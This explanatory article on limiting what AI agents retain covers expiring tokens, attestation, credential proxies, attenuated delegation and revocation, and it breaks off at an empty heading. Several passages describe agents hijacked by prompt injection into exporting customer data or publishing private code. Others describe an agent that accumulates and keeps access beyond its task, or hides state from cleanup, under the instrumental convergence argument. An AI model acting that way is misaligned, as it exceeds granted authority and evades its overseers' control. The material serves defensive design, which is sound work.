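# Designed impermanence for AI agents: short-lived credentials, disposable environments and time-limited delegation

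## What does an AI agent keep after a task ends, and why does it matter?

Designed impermanence is the practice of building AI agents so that little of what they gain in one task carries over to the next. Engineers issue credentials that expire within minutes or hours, grant permissions for a set time, and destroy the agent's computing environment when the task ends. Most of these techniques come from older computer security. They matter more for agents because an agent works inside other people's systems using access that someone granted, and that access does not end automatically when the agent stops.

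An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A program sends the model text containing the request, some instructions and a list of available tools. If the model's reply calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. One execution from start to shutdown is called a run. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a run.

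*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents an AI agent system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model, including its prompts, memory, tool definitions and handling of credentials. Credentials are the secrets or signed tokens that prove to a service that their holder may act. E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates the task, also called the principal. Separating these parts guards against crediting the model with what the rest of the system does. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose results showed that redesigning the commands and feedback can change performance even with the same model.

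Because the weights do not change during a run, whatever an agent keeps from a task is stored in the harness, the environment, or the records of services that accept its credentials. Engineers can find and clear those places, but replacing the model does not clear them. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved an installed agent to a different machine, to a different chat application, and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. Its memory, installed identity and old task records remained intact. The tests covered Zhao and Zhao's own software and a handful of supervised tasks, and they do not show that the agent behaved the same way afterwards, but they do show that "the agent" can outlast any particular model.

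### Six kinds of persistence

In an invented example, a software company finds that some customers pay twice when they change plans mid-month, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent copies the code, reads the billing logs, and asks to see a few customer records, so the engineer gives it a database password. It sets up a test database on the company's cloud account. It repeatedly asks permission to run the payment provider's command-line tool, and the engineer, tired of the prompts, clicks "always allow". The agent writes a patch, the tests pass, and the engineer merges it before lunch.

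Zhu and Cai distinguish six things that people tend to lump together as "persistent." If nobody cleans up, the billing task leaves something behind in each category.

| Kind of persistence | What it means | What the billing task leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The conversation survives from turn to turn | A transcript with customer names and log extracts in it |
| Task | Work can pause and resume | A saved plan with one open item: refund the affected customers |
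| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections carry over to later encounters | A note giving the address of the customer database |
| Skill | Procedures learned in one task stay available | A script that reverses and reissues a customer's charges |
| Environmental | Changes to the outside world remain | The merged patch, and a test database still running with copied records |
| Authority | Credentials or permission outlast the interaction | The database password, a log-service token, the "always allow" rule |

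Zhao and Zhao treat the transcript as raw evidence of an interaction, and count as memory only the facts or commitments that the harness selects from it and stores. A transcript that no later run loads has no effect on later behaviour, but anyone who can open the file can still read the customer data in it.

Task state is useful only for a short time. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the live state of a job (open files, partial plans, checkpoints) disappears when a process stops unless the software saves it. Coding agents such as OpenHands save it so that they can resume where they stopped, but resuming too late is risky. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state between tasks, describes agents that treat a finished or cancelled task as open, or resume an obligation whose conditions have changed. For example, if the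 finance team refunds the billing customers by hand that afternoon, an agent that resumes the saved plan on Monday will refund them again.

An error in a saved skill can do more harm than an error in a memory, because the agent can execute a skill, while a remembered fact is evidence that the model may weigh against other evidence. An outdated note about the database leads to a failed connection, but an outdated charging script moves money wrongly. Both are also hard to delete completely. Ding and colleagues point out that a deletion often changes only the main store, while summaries and search indexes built from it keep the content.

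Changes in the environment are the hardest to reverse, because the agent often does not own what it changed. Nobody can literally unsend an email or undo a charge. Ding and colleagues point to compensation, an idea from databases in which each step of a long operation is paired with a step that offsets it, such as a refund for a payment.

The last thing an agent may keep is authority, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines as the range of resources a party may reach and effects it may cause. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant hands part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive step or a wider grant. In the billing case, the engineer meant to give an approval, but the software recorded a permission with no end date. This mix-up is common in real products. *When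 Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that approvals can persist across tasks and sessions, so later actions skip a prompt the user would otherwise see.

Retained authority is more worrying than the other things an agent keeps because it lets the agent act on them. A saved note may contain a database's address, but the agent needs the password to open the database. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about scheduled agents, which may return to a live system after its policies have changed. They conclude that durable permission carries a qualitatively different risk from durable memory.

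Researchers have paid less attention to controlling how an agent's stored state affects its actions than to retrieving that state. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents by topic. Retrieving stored state came up in 269 and writing it in 200. Authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action, came up in 72, and only 27 described any way to roll back decisions based on bad state. The counts depend on judgement (a second coder's labels agreed with the first's at 0.82 on some categories and 0.74 on others), and the corpus doesn't include every relevant work. But the search deliberately looked for work on authority and rollback, so the search method probably doesn't explain the gap.

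Ding and colleagues address the reasonable objection that rollback may be rare because most agent state is disposable, so a wrong preference can simply be overwritten. They accept this for state that really is short-lived, but argue that it fails once state both lasts and has consequences. An agent that resets between tasks trivially meets their safety conditions because it forgets everything, but they add that such an agent is useless for work that spans many sessions. Much of the case for designed impermanence rests on the safety gained by forgetting, and most of the case against it rests on the loss of continuity between sessions.

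### Accumulation risk and its sources

Accumulation risk is the risk that an agent builds up more access, resources, information or influence across its tasks than any one task needed. After fixing a billing problem, an agent may still have the database password it used. After fifty tasks around the same company, its account might be able to read the customer records, change the website, start servers and message every employee, although nobody decided that one program should be able to do all of that. This build-up can cause harm in three ways.

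An attacker can steal what an agent holds, either by taking a credential directly or by planting text that the model follows as if it were an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket whose presentation counts as proof that the presenter has access. A service that works this way accepts the ticket from anyone who holds it, including a thief. Cleaning up after each task limits what a thief can take to what the current task needed, though it doesn't prevent the theft.

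An agent can keep permissions it no longer needs even when no attacker is involved. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case similar to the billing one, in which an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. At first the agent needs the first file and its test. When it later needs to edit the second file, a monitor between the agent and its tools grants permission, then withdraws it once the tests pass because the agent no longer needs it. Most coding agents skip the withdrawal because their users set permissions for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro calls the leftover permission "lingering authority" and compared his monitor with a version that made identical grants but never revoked them. After the grants should have ended, the revoking monitor refused all 10 attempts to reuse them, and the other version allowed all 10. These ten scripted cases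 don't measure how often agents reuse stale access in practice, but both versions had the same success rate, which shows that an agent can do the task equally well either way.

People grant agents broad, open-ended permissions because it is easier than predicting what access a task will require. An agent chooses its own path, so the person granting access often cannot tell beforehand which files or services it will need. Zhou and Zhang treat this uncertainty as a basic difficulty of controlling agents. Standing permission can be sensible, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends it for routine, reversible, low-stakes work, while also calling for automatic revocation when conditions change. But a permission that was reasonable for one job tends to expand beyond it. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a user's preference for fast checkout becomes, over many small interactions,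 permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase.

The agent itself might seek more than it needs. The usual reason for expecting this is the instrumental convergence argument, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012 and 2014. The argument is that a system with almost any goal will generally do better if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more money, computing power, information and access. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to pursue these things unless its goals or circumstances give it a stronger reason not to. This doesn't require the system to be malicious or to want power for its own sake. For example, an agent whose only aim is to fix billing bugs has a reason to keep the database password, because it could use the password to fix future bugs.

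The argument depends heavily on its last step. An agent that cares only about fixing the current bug has reasons to gather extra access during the run but hardly any to keep it afterwards. The argument applies across tasks when the agent's goals extend beyond the current one, and whether training produces such goals is an open empirical question. Expiry also works differently here than it does against carelessness, because it removes the access but not the motive. An agent that wanted to keep something could try to store it somewhere the cleanup doesn't reach, or leave it for another agent to find.

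### Where the remedies come from

The main remedies all originated outside AI. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the classic source of least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Engineers usually read the rule as a limit on how much access a program gets, and say less about how long it keeps that access. Zhang and colleagues call this a temporal blind spot. A grant that is minimal when it is issued can be excessive a week later, even if its terms haven't changed.

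Time limits came into common use with Kerberos, a login system that MIT built in the 1980s for its campus network. Users proved their identity once to a central server and received a ticket, which they then showed to services such as printers and file servers. Each ticket expired within hours, so a thief could use a stolen one for the rest of the day at most.

The closest precedent for time-limited agent permissions is the lease, which Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, defined as "a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period". In their system, workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and the server had to avoid changing a file while a workstation still relied on its old copy. So it issued each copy with a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which it would not change the file without the workstation's consent. If the workstation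 crashed and could not answer, the server waited for the lease to run out. Nobody had to detect the crash, find the machine or send it a message. Expiry is attractive for agents for the same reason, because a right that ends by default needs no cleanup step that somebody can forget.

Shorter leases need more frequent renewal, and Gray and Cheriton calculated how much traffic this adds. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and a lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers about 1 + Rt reads, so renewal traffic is roughly 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if the workstation checked with the server on every read. They measured R = 0.864, so a ten-second lease covers between nine and ten reads and cuts the checking traffic to about a tenth. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, which is why they thought ten seconds was a good choice. On a slower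 network with a 0.1-second round trip, responses were 10.1% slower with ten-second leases than with permanent ones, and 3.6% slower with thirty-second leases.

The analogy has a limit, because Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers "non-Byzantine" failures, in which a machine crashes or loses contact, but not machines that cheat. An agent that finishes the billing fix and never hands back the password is like the crashed workstation, and a time limit fully solves that problem. An agent or thief that copies the customer table in the ten minutes before expiry is like the cheating machine, and the copy remains after the lease runs out.

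## How do short-lived credentials and just-in-time access work?

The billing agent's database password never expires, and many other agents also use credentials that don't expire. The most common is the API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with every request to a web service. An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs call. The service looks up the key and allows whatever the key's owner permitted. An engineer can create a key in a minute and paste it into a settings file. *Back to the Future*, by identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, notes that this is often the fastest way to get an agent prototype running.

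A static key doesn't identify its holder. Anyone who has it can use it from any machine, which is why engineers call it a bearer credential. It usually gives access to the whole service, even if the task needs only a small part. It also stays valid until somebody replaces it, and replacing it is awkward because every program that uses it needs the new key at the same time. For these reasons, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static keys an "antipattern" for agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They wrote their proposals for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards.

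*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them still working, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools. Ganesan describes two attacks that exploited such secrets. Malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used the AI command-line tools already on those machines to search for them. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into other packages its victims maintained. The worm relied on tokens that lasted a long time and worked from any machine, and engineers can remove both properties.

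### Proving which program is running

A program has to prove its identity before it can receive a temporary credential. If the proof is another stored password, engineers still have a long-lived secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform supply the proof. A workload is a running program with a particular job, and Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload so that existing methods apply to it.

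The best-established method is SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads and giving them cryptographic proof of their names. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends it for agents inside companies. In a typical installation, a small helper program runs on each machine. When the billing agent's harness starts, it contacts the helper without presenting a password. In a check called attestation, the helper asks the operating system which process is calling and collects facts about it, such as the account it runs under and the packaged copy of the software it started from. It then compares these facts with a register in which engineers have described the real billing agent. If they match, the helper returns a signed document containing the agent's name, an expiry time and usually a fresh cryptographic key.

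Kasselman and colleagues would let the evidence affect the credential, including how long it lasts. A risky deployment might need several independent signals, such as hardware evidence that nobody has altered the software, before the platform issues or renews a credential.

Attestation does not detect prompt injection, because it identifies the program, and an injection changes only the text that the program feeds to the model. A billing agent that has just read a poisoned log entry runs the same code from the same package as before, so it still passes the check.

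### Exchanging the proof for an access token

To read customer records, the agent needs more than its identity document, so the harness contacts an issuer, a server whose signature the billing service accepts. Most issuers follow OAuth 2.0, the framework that lets one website read a person's calendar on another without learning the password. In OAuth, the issuer is called the "authorization server", and it hands out access tokens, which allow stated actions until they expire.

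RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, defines how a program exchanges one token for another. The harness sends its existing token, the name of the service it needs to use, and the scope it is requesting, meaning the actions and resources the new token should cover. It can add a second token to distinguish the party doing the work from the party it works for. The issuer applies the company's policy and returns a new token with its lifetime in seconds. The new token may allow less than the harness requested. Cloud companies run similar exchanges, usually called security token services. Amazon's gives a program temporary credentials for a role that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, so a five-minute token has to come from a different issuer.

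Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short pieces of signed text that anyone can read but only the issuer can produce. The billing agent's read token would contain the agent's name, the engineer's name, the name of the billing service, the scope and the expiry time. When a request arrives, the service checks the signature against the issuer's public key, then checks that the token is meant for this service, covers this action and has not expired. It can do this without contacting the issuer.

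Other tokens are meaningless strings, so the service has to check each one with the issuer, a process OAuth calls introspection. The choice between the two designs largely determines whether anyone can cancel a token early.

### Fifteen minutes of the billing task

Suppose the company has removed the shared database password and put its customer records behind a service that accepts tokens. The engineer starts the billing agent at 10:00. The agent needs to read records for most of the task and to change them only at the end, when it corrects the accounts of customers who paid twice. The table shows how much time the tokens would have left if a thief copied everything the agent held in a given minute and used it elsewhere.

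| Minute | What happens | Reading time the thief gets | Writing time the thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness proves its identity and receives a 15-minute read token | 15 minutes | None |
| 1 to 8 | The agent reads logs and records and finds the fault | 14 minutes, falling to 7 | None |
| 9 | The engineer approves a 5-minute write token | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 | The agent corrects the accounts | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
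| 11 | The agent checks its corrections | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 12 | The agent finishes and shuts down | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 13 | Nothing is running | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 14 | The write token expires | 1 minute | None |
| 15 | The read token expires | None | None |

A thief who copied the old password in any of these minutes could have read and written until somebody changed it. Stolen tokens are most useful in minute 9 and useless from minute 15. The access that remains in minutes 12 to 14 is residual authority, the kind of leftover permission that Santos-Grueiro's monitor withdrew. The harness can remove it by telling the issuer to cancel both tokens when the agent finishes.

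The real figures would be a little worse because the JSON Web Token standard lets a service accept a token for a short time after it expires, usually no more than a few minutes, to allow for differences between machines' clocks. This leeway hardly matters for a token that lasts a day, but it could nearly double the life of the write token.

The table also leaves out the identity document from minute 0. If that document lasts five minutes and the issuer accepts it more than once, a thief who copies it in minute 2 can wait until just before minute 5 and exchange it for a new read token, which runs until almost minute 20 because the two lifetimes add up. Issuers can prevent this by accepting each document only once, or by requiring proof that the sender also holds the agent's private key.

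An attacker who controls the agent while it runs is in a much stronger position than one who copies its tokens. If the model is following the attacker's instructions, the attacker doesn't need to steal tokens, because the harness will use them on the attacker's behalf and request more when they expire. The scope of each token, the approval in minute 9 and the end of the run limit what that attacker can do.

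### Approving the write token

The approval in minute 9 is an example of just-in-time elevation, in which an agent starts with little access and gains more when a step needs it. Kurtz and Krawiecka define just-in-time provisioning as granting access for a specific task and revoking it automatically when the task is complete. They pair it with zero standing privilege, the rule that an idle agent should have no access. Both ideas are old in corporate security, but NIST acknowledges that companies still don't apply them everywhere.

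Often no person needs to approve the request, because the issuer can apply a written rule, for example that the billing agent may read logs whenever it has an open ticket. Approval can also come from an existing review process. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for proposing an infrastructure change and for applying it. The agent can draft the change and preview its effects, and the change then goes through the same checks as a human engineer's.

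For sensitive steps, the issuer can ask a person for approval. The Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol lets it send a notification to the engineer's phone, where the engineer approves or refuses without the agent ever handling their login. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window is enough only if it produces a grant from the issuer that the service can verify. Under that rule, the "always allow" button in the billing example would not have counted as authorisation, because it was only a local setting. They also note that CIBA assumes the program starts the request and fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises halfway through a task.

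Ganesan proposes a tighter version in which the person's approval device signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact action, such as one correction to one account, so the agent can't reuse the approval for something else. He has not fully implemented the system, so there is no evidence yet of how people would cope with it.

One objection to asking people for approval is that they stop reading the prompts. NIST's specialists compare this to attacks in which criminals send login notifications until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop, and they expect agents that send many prompts to teach users the same habit. Approving a plan in advance reduces the number of prompts. But South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that authorising a flexible agent in advance is in tension with least privilege, because the permission has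 to cover steps that the agent may never take. A sensible compromise is to approve reads automatically by rule and keep human approval for the few writes that would be hard to reverse.

### Tying a token to one machine

An ordinary access token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it during the few minutes before it expires. RFC 9449, an IETF standard from 2023, addresses this with a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The harness creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every later call, the harness sends the token and a new signed note containing the time, the type of request, the address and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the key used to sign the note matches the fingerprint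 in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't sign a valid note without the private key.

Mutual TLS gives a similar guarantee at a lower level, by having both ends prove their identity when they open an encrypted connection. It works well inside a company's own network. But Kasselman and colleagues explain that many networks have intermediaries that end one encrypted connection and open another, which breaks the link between the caller and the service. Signing each request separately still works across those intermediaries.

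Binding a credential to a private key fails if the thief copies the key too. Ganesan's design depends on security chips in laptops and servers, which can hold a key that never leaves the chip. Malicious code on the same machine can still ask the chip to sign something, so a separate program controls the chip and signs only for processes it launched itself. Ganesan acknowledges that some operating systems can't reliably show which process launched which, and on those systems he relies on human approval for high-risk actions.

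### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Kasselman and colleagues go further and require that the model never has access to credentials, so that it can't reveal them even if a malicious web page tells it to. The usual method is a credential proxy, a program between the agent and outside services. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential. The proxy checks which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived token for that one call, attaches it and forwards the request. Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep a key from the agent when a service accepts only static keys, as the payment provider in the billing example might.

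The proxy hides the credential but still carries out the agent's requests. If a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to export the customer table, the billing agent may follow it by sending an ordinary request, and the proxy will attach a valid token. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In one of Ganesan's cases, from 2025, a malicious GitHub issue (a public comment reporting a problem) led an agent to read its user's private code and publish it in a public proposal. Neither a shorter token life nor a proxy would have made much difference, since the agent used its access as soon as it read the instruction. A token limited to one repository would have kept the private code out of reach.

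Thakker lists other ways proxies can fail. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, no one can tell from the service's logs which agent made a request. If the proxy or its store of secrets runs on the same machine as the agent, an attacker who takes over the machine gets both. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, restricting the proxy to named destinations and keeping its permissions narrow.

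When a proxy or tool forwards the token it received, every program along the route can leak it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a forwarded access token in a crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They recommend exchanging the token at the first service for a transaction token, which fixes the details of a single operation. A transaction token for refunding one customer 40 dollars can't be used to refund 400 dollars or pay anyone else.

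### What expiry leaves open

Some tasks take longer than any sensible access token lifetime. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, which may last for weeks and lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Thakker calls a refresh token in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name". If the harness stores it beside the access token, a thief can take the refresh token instead and use it to obtain new access tokens.

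The simplest way to protect a refresh token is to keep it in a separate program that the agent can't read. Under the IETF's OAuth security guidance, issuers should also protect refresh tokens for software that can't keep a secret of its own by binding the token to a key, replacing it at every use, or both. If a replaced token reappears, two parties have held it, and the issuer can cancel the whole series. Agents with a workload identity can often prove their identity again instead of using a refresh token, and Kasselman and colleagues treat each such renewal as a chance to re-examine the agent's software and surroundings.

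Renewal brings back some of the problem of standing access. A three-hour billing run would use twelve 15-minute read tokens in succession. If the issuer grants every renewal automatically, the agent effectively has standing access for three hours. The short lifetime still helps if a token is copied or the agent crashes, because access ends when the current token expires. But it doesn't stop an agent that keeps working after its task is no longer needed. To stop that agent, the issuer needs grounds for refusing renewal, such as a limit on the whole run or a closed ticket.

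Expiry also doesn't undo what somebody did with the token. If a five-minute token can create accounts, somebody can use it to create one with a permanent password. The defence is to leave the power to create credentials out of the token's scope. Thakker extends the point to the agent's storage, because a hijacked agent may have written an instruction into its memory, a shared settings file or a reply template, and the next run will load it even with a fresh token. So he counts an attack as over only when somebody has cleaned everything the agent could write to.

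Agents also do a lot in a few minutes. In the costliest incident Thakker saw this year, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. At that average rate, they would spend roughly $3,500 before a 15-minute token expired.

Because short-lived tokens expire on their own, Kasselman and colleagues describe them as an alternative to explicit revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires. This is right for the write token, since few security teams would notice a theft and react within five minutes. It is less convincing for an eight-hour token, and it doesn't cover the refresh token or the agent's registered identity. Those are the first things to cancel after a theft, because they can be used to get new tokens.

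Cancelling an access token early works only if the service receiving it can detect the cancellation. A service that checks every token with the issuer will detect it at the next request, but must make an extra call each time. A service that only checks signatures locally will accept a cancelled token until it expires, much as Gray and Cheriton's server had to wait out a lease. Alternatively, the issuer can broadcast warnings. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework carries messages such as "session revoked" or "risk level changed" between companies' systems. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to act on these without undue delay, but make subscribing optional. Without a subscription or a call to the issuer, a cancelled token keeps working until it expires, so engineers should choose its lifetime with that delay in mind.

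### Agent identity standards in 2026

Most of the components are already standardized. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, and token exchange and DPoP are both published IETF standards. Standards bodies are still writing the specifications for combining them for agents.

At the IETF, the Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group is doing this work. Its charter, set out in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, covers workloads in general and does not single out agents. The group has adopted the proposals by Kasselman and colleagues, and a group document named draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced their last version of July 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make the text a standard. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

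The WIMSE working group planned to submit its main token format in March 2025, according to the milestones in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, but the corresponding document, IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), was still a draft in June 2026. The draft requires a workload to prove that it holds a private key, so the eventual standard should rule out plain bearer credentials for this purpose. A companion document, IETF's *Workload Identity Practices*, describes how platforms already give programs credentials without long-lived secrets. In April 2026, the group was about to send it for IETF-wide review.

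In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, outlines a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on how organisations use agents, which standards they follow and how they control prompt injection. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's notice for a conference session on the feedback. By November the centre had published a summary of the comments, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence) still listed the project as soliciting comments. NIST has not yet issued a finished guide.

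NIST has asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Kasselman and colleagues favour a stable name and require durable, tamper-evident logs, because once an agent's credentials are gone, investigators still need to trace what it did. A name grants no access by itself, so it can last for years while the permissions attached to it last for minutes.

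Practice lags well behind these documents. South recalls that MCP was originally designed without authentication and that its community later settled on OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

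## How can a person lend an agent authority for a limited time?

Besides verifying which program is running, the billing service must also check which person the agent works for, what that person allowed, and when the permission ends. Time-bound delegation covers these points by letting a principal give an agent part of their own authority until a set time or event. Putting an expiry time in a token is easy, but it is harder to decide what should end the grant and to keep its limits intact when one agent passes work to another.

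### Acting for a user or as the user

The easiest way to give an agent a person's authority is to let it use that person's login. If the billing agent works inside the engineer's session, it can do everything the engineer can for as long as the session lasts. The payment service logs each corrected account as the engineer's work, and the company can't shut the agent out without shutting out the engineer too. South calls this impersonation and wants "on behalf of" tokens to replace it.

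An "on behalf of" token in JSON Web Token format has the engineer's name in its subject field and the agent's name in its actor field. A service that reads both fields can log both names, block the agent without blocking the engineer, and allow only actions within both the engineer's permissions and the agent's scope. When one agent calls another, the token can also list the earlier agents. Under RFC 8693, services must not use those earlier names to decide access, so the list can help an investigator afterwards but doesn't limit what the latest agent can do.

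These tokens help only where a service checks them. South points to agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which use web pages by clicking and typing. They bypass the programming interface where a service would check the token, and their clicks are hard to distinguish from the user's.

An agent may also work for several people at once. In South's example, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so its replies could reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. The safe scope would be only the data that everyone in the channel is allowed to see. But OAuth assumes a single user, and South knows of no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

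### Passing on less at each step

An agent that splits a job among other agents has to lend them some of its borrowed authority. Write a grant as a pair (S, e), where S is the set of actions and resources it covers and e is its expiry time. If an agent holding (S, e) passes on a grant (S′, e′), the new grant is valid only if

S′ ⊆ S and e′ ≤ e.

Security engineers call this attenuation. When it is applied at every step of a chain, the scopes satisfy S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ and the expiry times satisfy e₀ ≥ e₁ ≥ … ≥ eₙ, so no agent in the chain can exceed the scope of the person's own grant or act after it expires.

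Suppose the billing fault turns out to be large, and the billing agent brings in two helpers.

| Grant | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to billing agent | Read logs, read customer records, correct accounts | 12:00 |
| Billing agent to analysis agent | Read logs, read customer records | 11:00 |
| Analysis agent to log agent | Read June's logs | 10:30 |

The log agent can't correct an account, because the analysis agent never had that permission to pass on. If the log agent is still reading at 10:30, the analysis agent can extend its time to 11:00 at most. Running past 11:00 requires a new grant from the billing agent.

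Engineers can enforce the rule centrally or inside the token. With token exchange, the analysis agent requests a narrower token from the issuer each time it hands out work. South notes that this makes cancelling simpler but adds a delay at every step. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting anyone. The issuer uses a secret key K and the token's identifier to compute a keyed fingerprint, s₀ = HMAC(K, id). To add a restriction c₁, such as "June only", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on the token with s₁ in place of s₀. The service has K, so it can repeat the calculation and check each restriction. The next agent can add c₂ but can't remove c₁, because that would require s₀, which it can't compute from s₁.

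In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the grant it passes on, and the system rejects a request for wider authority as malformed. To check a token, the verifier starts at the last agent and works back to the original grant. At each step, it checks the signature, compares the grant with a saved copy of its parent's limits, and looks for cancellations, without relying on any earlier check. Separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a delegation chain can be.

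Narrowing each grant does not limit what several agents can do together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both grants satisfy S′ ⊆ S, but the user ends up with two items. Limiting the total requires a separate condition. If the parent has a budget of B, has spent p, and hands out b₁, …, bₖ, then p + b₁ + … + bₖ must not exceed B. Some component has to keep that running total, and each agent has to reserve its share in one indivisible step, or two agents can both claim the last item.

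Retries cause the same problem. Ordinary software repeats a timed-out request with the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead split the order or switch tools after a timeout, and then the identifiers no longer match.

### Cancelling the first grant

After learning at 10:10 that the finance team has already found the fault, the engineer withdraws the billing agent's grant. The analysis agent and the log agent never dealt with the engineer, and their tokens still look valid.

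If every service checks the whole chain for cancellations on each call, the log agent's next request fails. If services check only signatures and expiry times, the log agent can read until 10:30 and the analysis agent until 11:00. The billing agent can keep correcting accounts until noon, 110 minutes after the engineer withdrew permission. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes cancelling a token as extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver validates it entirely offline.

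One compromise in that proposal is to make every token last about five minutes and force agents to renew, so that a cancellation takes effect at the next renewal. The expiry rule, e′ ≤ e, stops that delay from growing with each delegation. Suppose the billing agent renewed just before 10:10. Its token expires just before 10:15, and every token derived from it expires by then too. Without the rule, the analysis agent could take a fresh five-minute token just before 10:15, and the log agent another just before 10:20, so the log agent could keep reading until almost 10:25. Each further agent in the chain would add up to five minutes.

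Heartbeat-bound credentials work like leases. Each agent needs regular proof that its parent is still running, and it loses its authority when the proofs stop. According to Ding and colleagues, the protocol provably limits how long a sub-agent can keep acting after the operator who granted its authority has shut down. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that the limit holds only under the protocol's assumptions about timing and keys.

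Revocation can also cut off too many agents. Say a finance manager has separately asked the log agent to prepare a monthly report. *VERA* (2026) treats the delegations as a graph G, in which withdrawing a grant removes one edge e. The agents to cut off are those reachable before the removal but not after it: reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}). Here that means the billing agent and the analysis agent. The log agent stays active because the finance manager's grant still reaches it, but it should now work only within that grant. In a production system described in *xChk* (2026), deleting a parent agent revokes all its descendants and their API keys. That is easier to get right, but it could also stop the finance report.

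Cancelling every token may still leave work running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists what the first credential may already have set in motion: another token, a scheduled job with its own login, or a database change that will complete without checking the token again. It proposes treating each cancelled credential as evidence about that credential only, and recording everything else that came from the first credential as open or unknown until something confirms that it has stopped. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about requests that time out. If the billing agent sent a correction at 10:09 and got no reply, cancelling its token prevents a retry, but someone still has to ask the billing service whether the correction went through.

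### Designs with explicit limits

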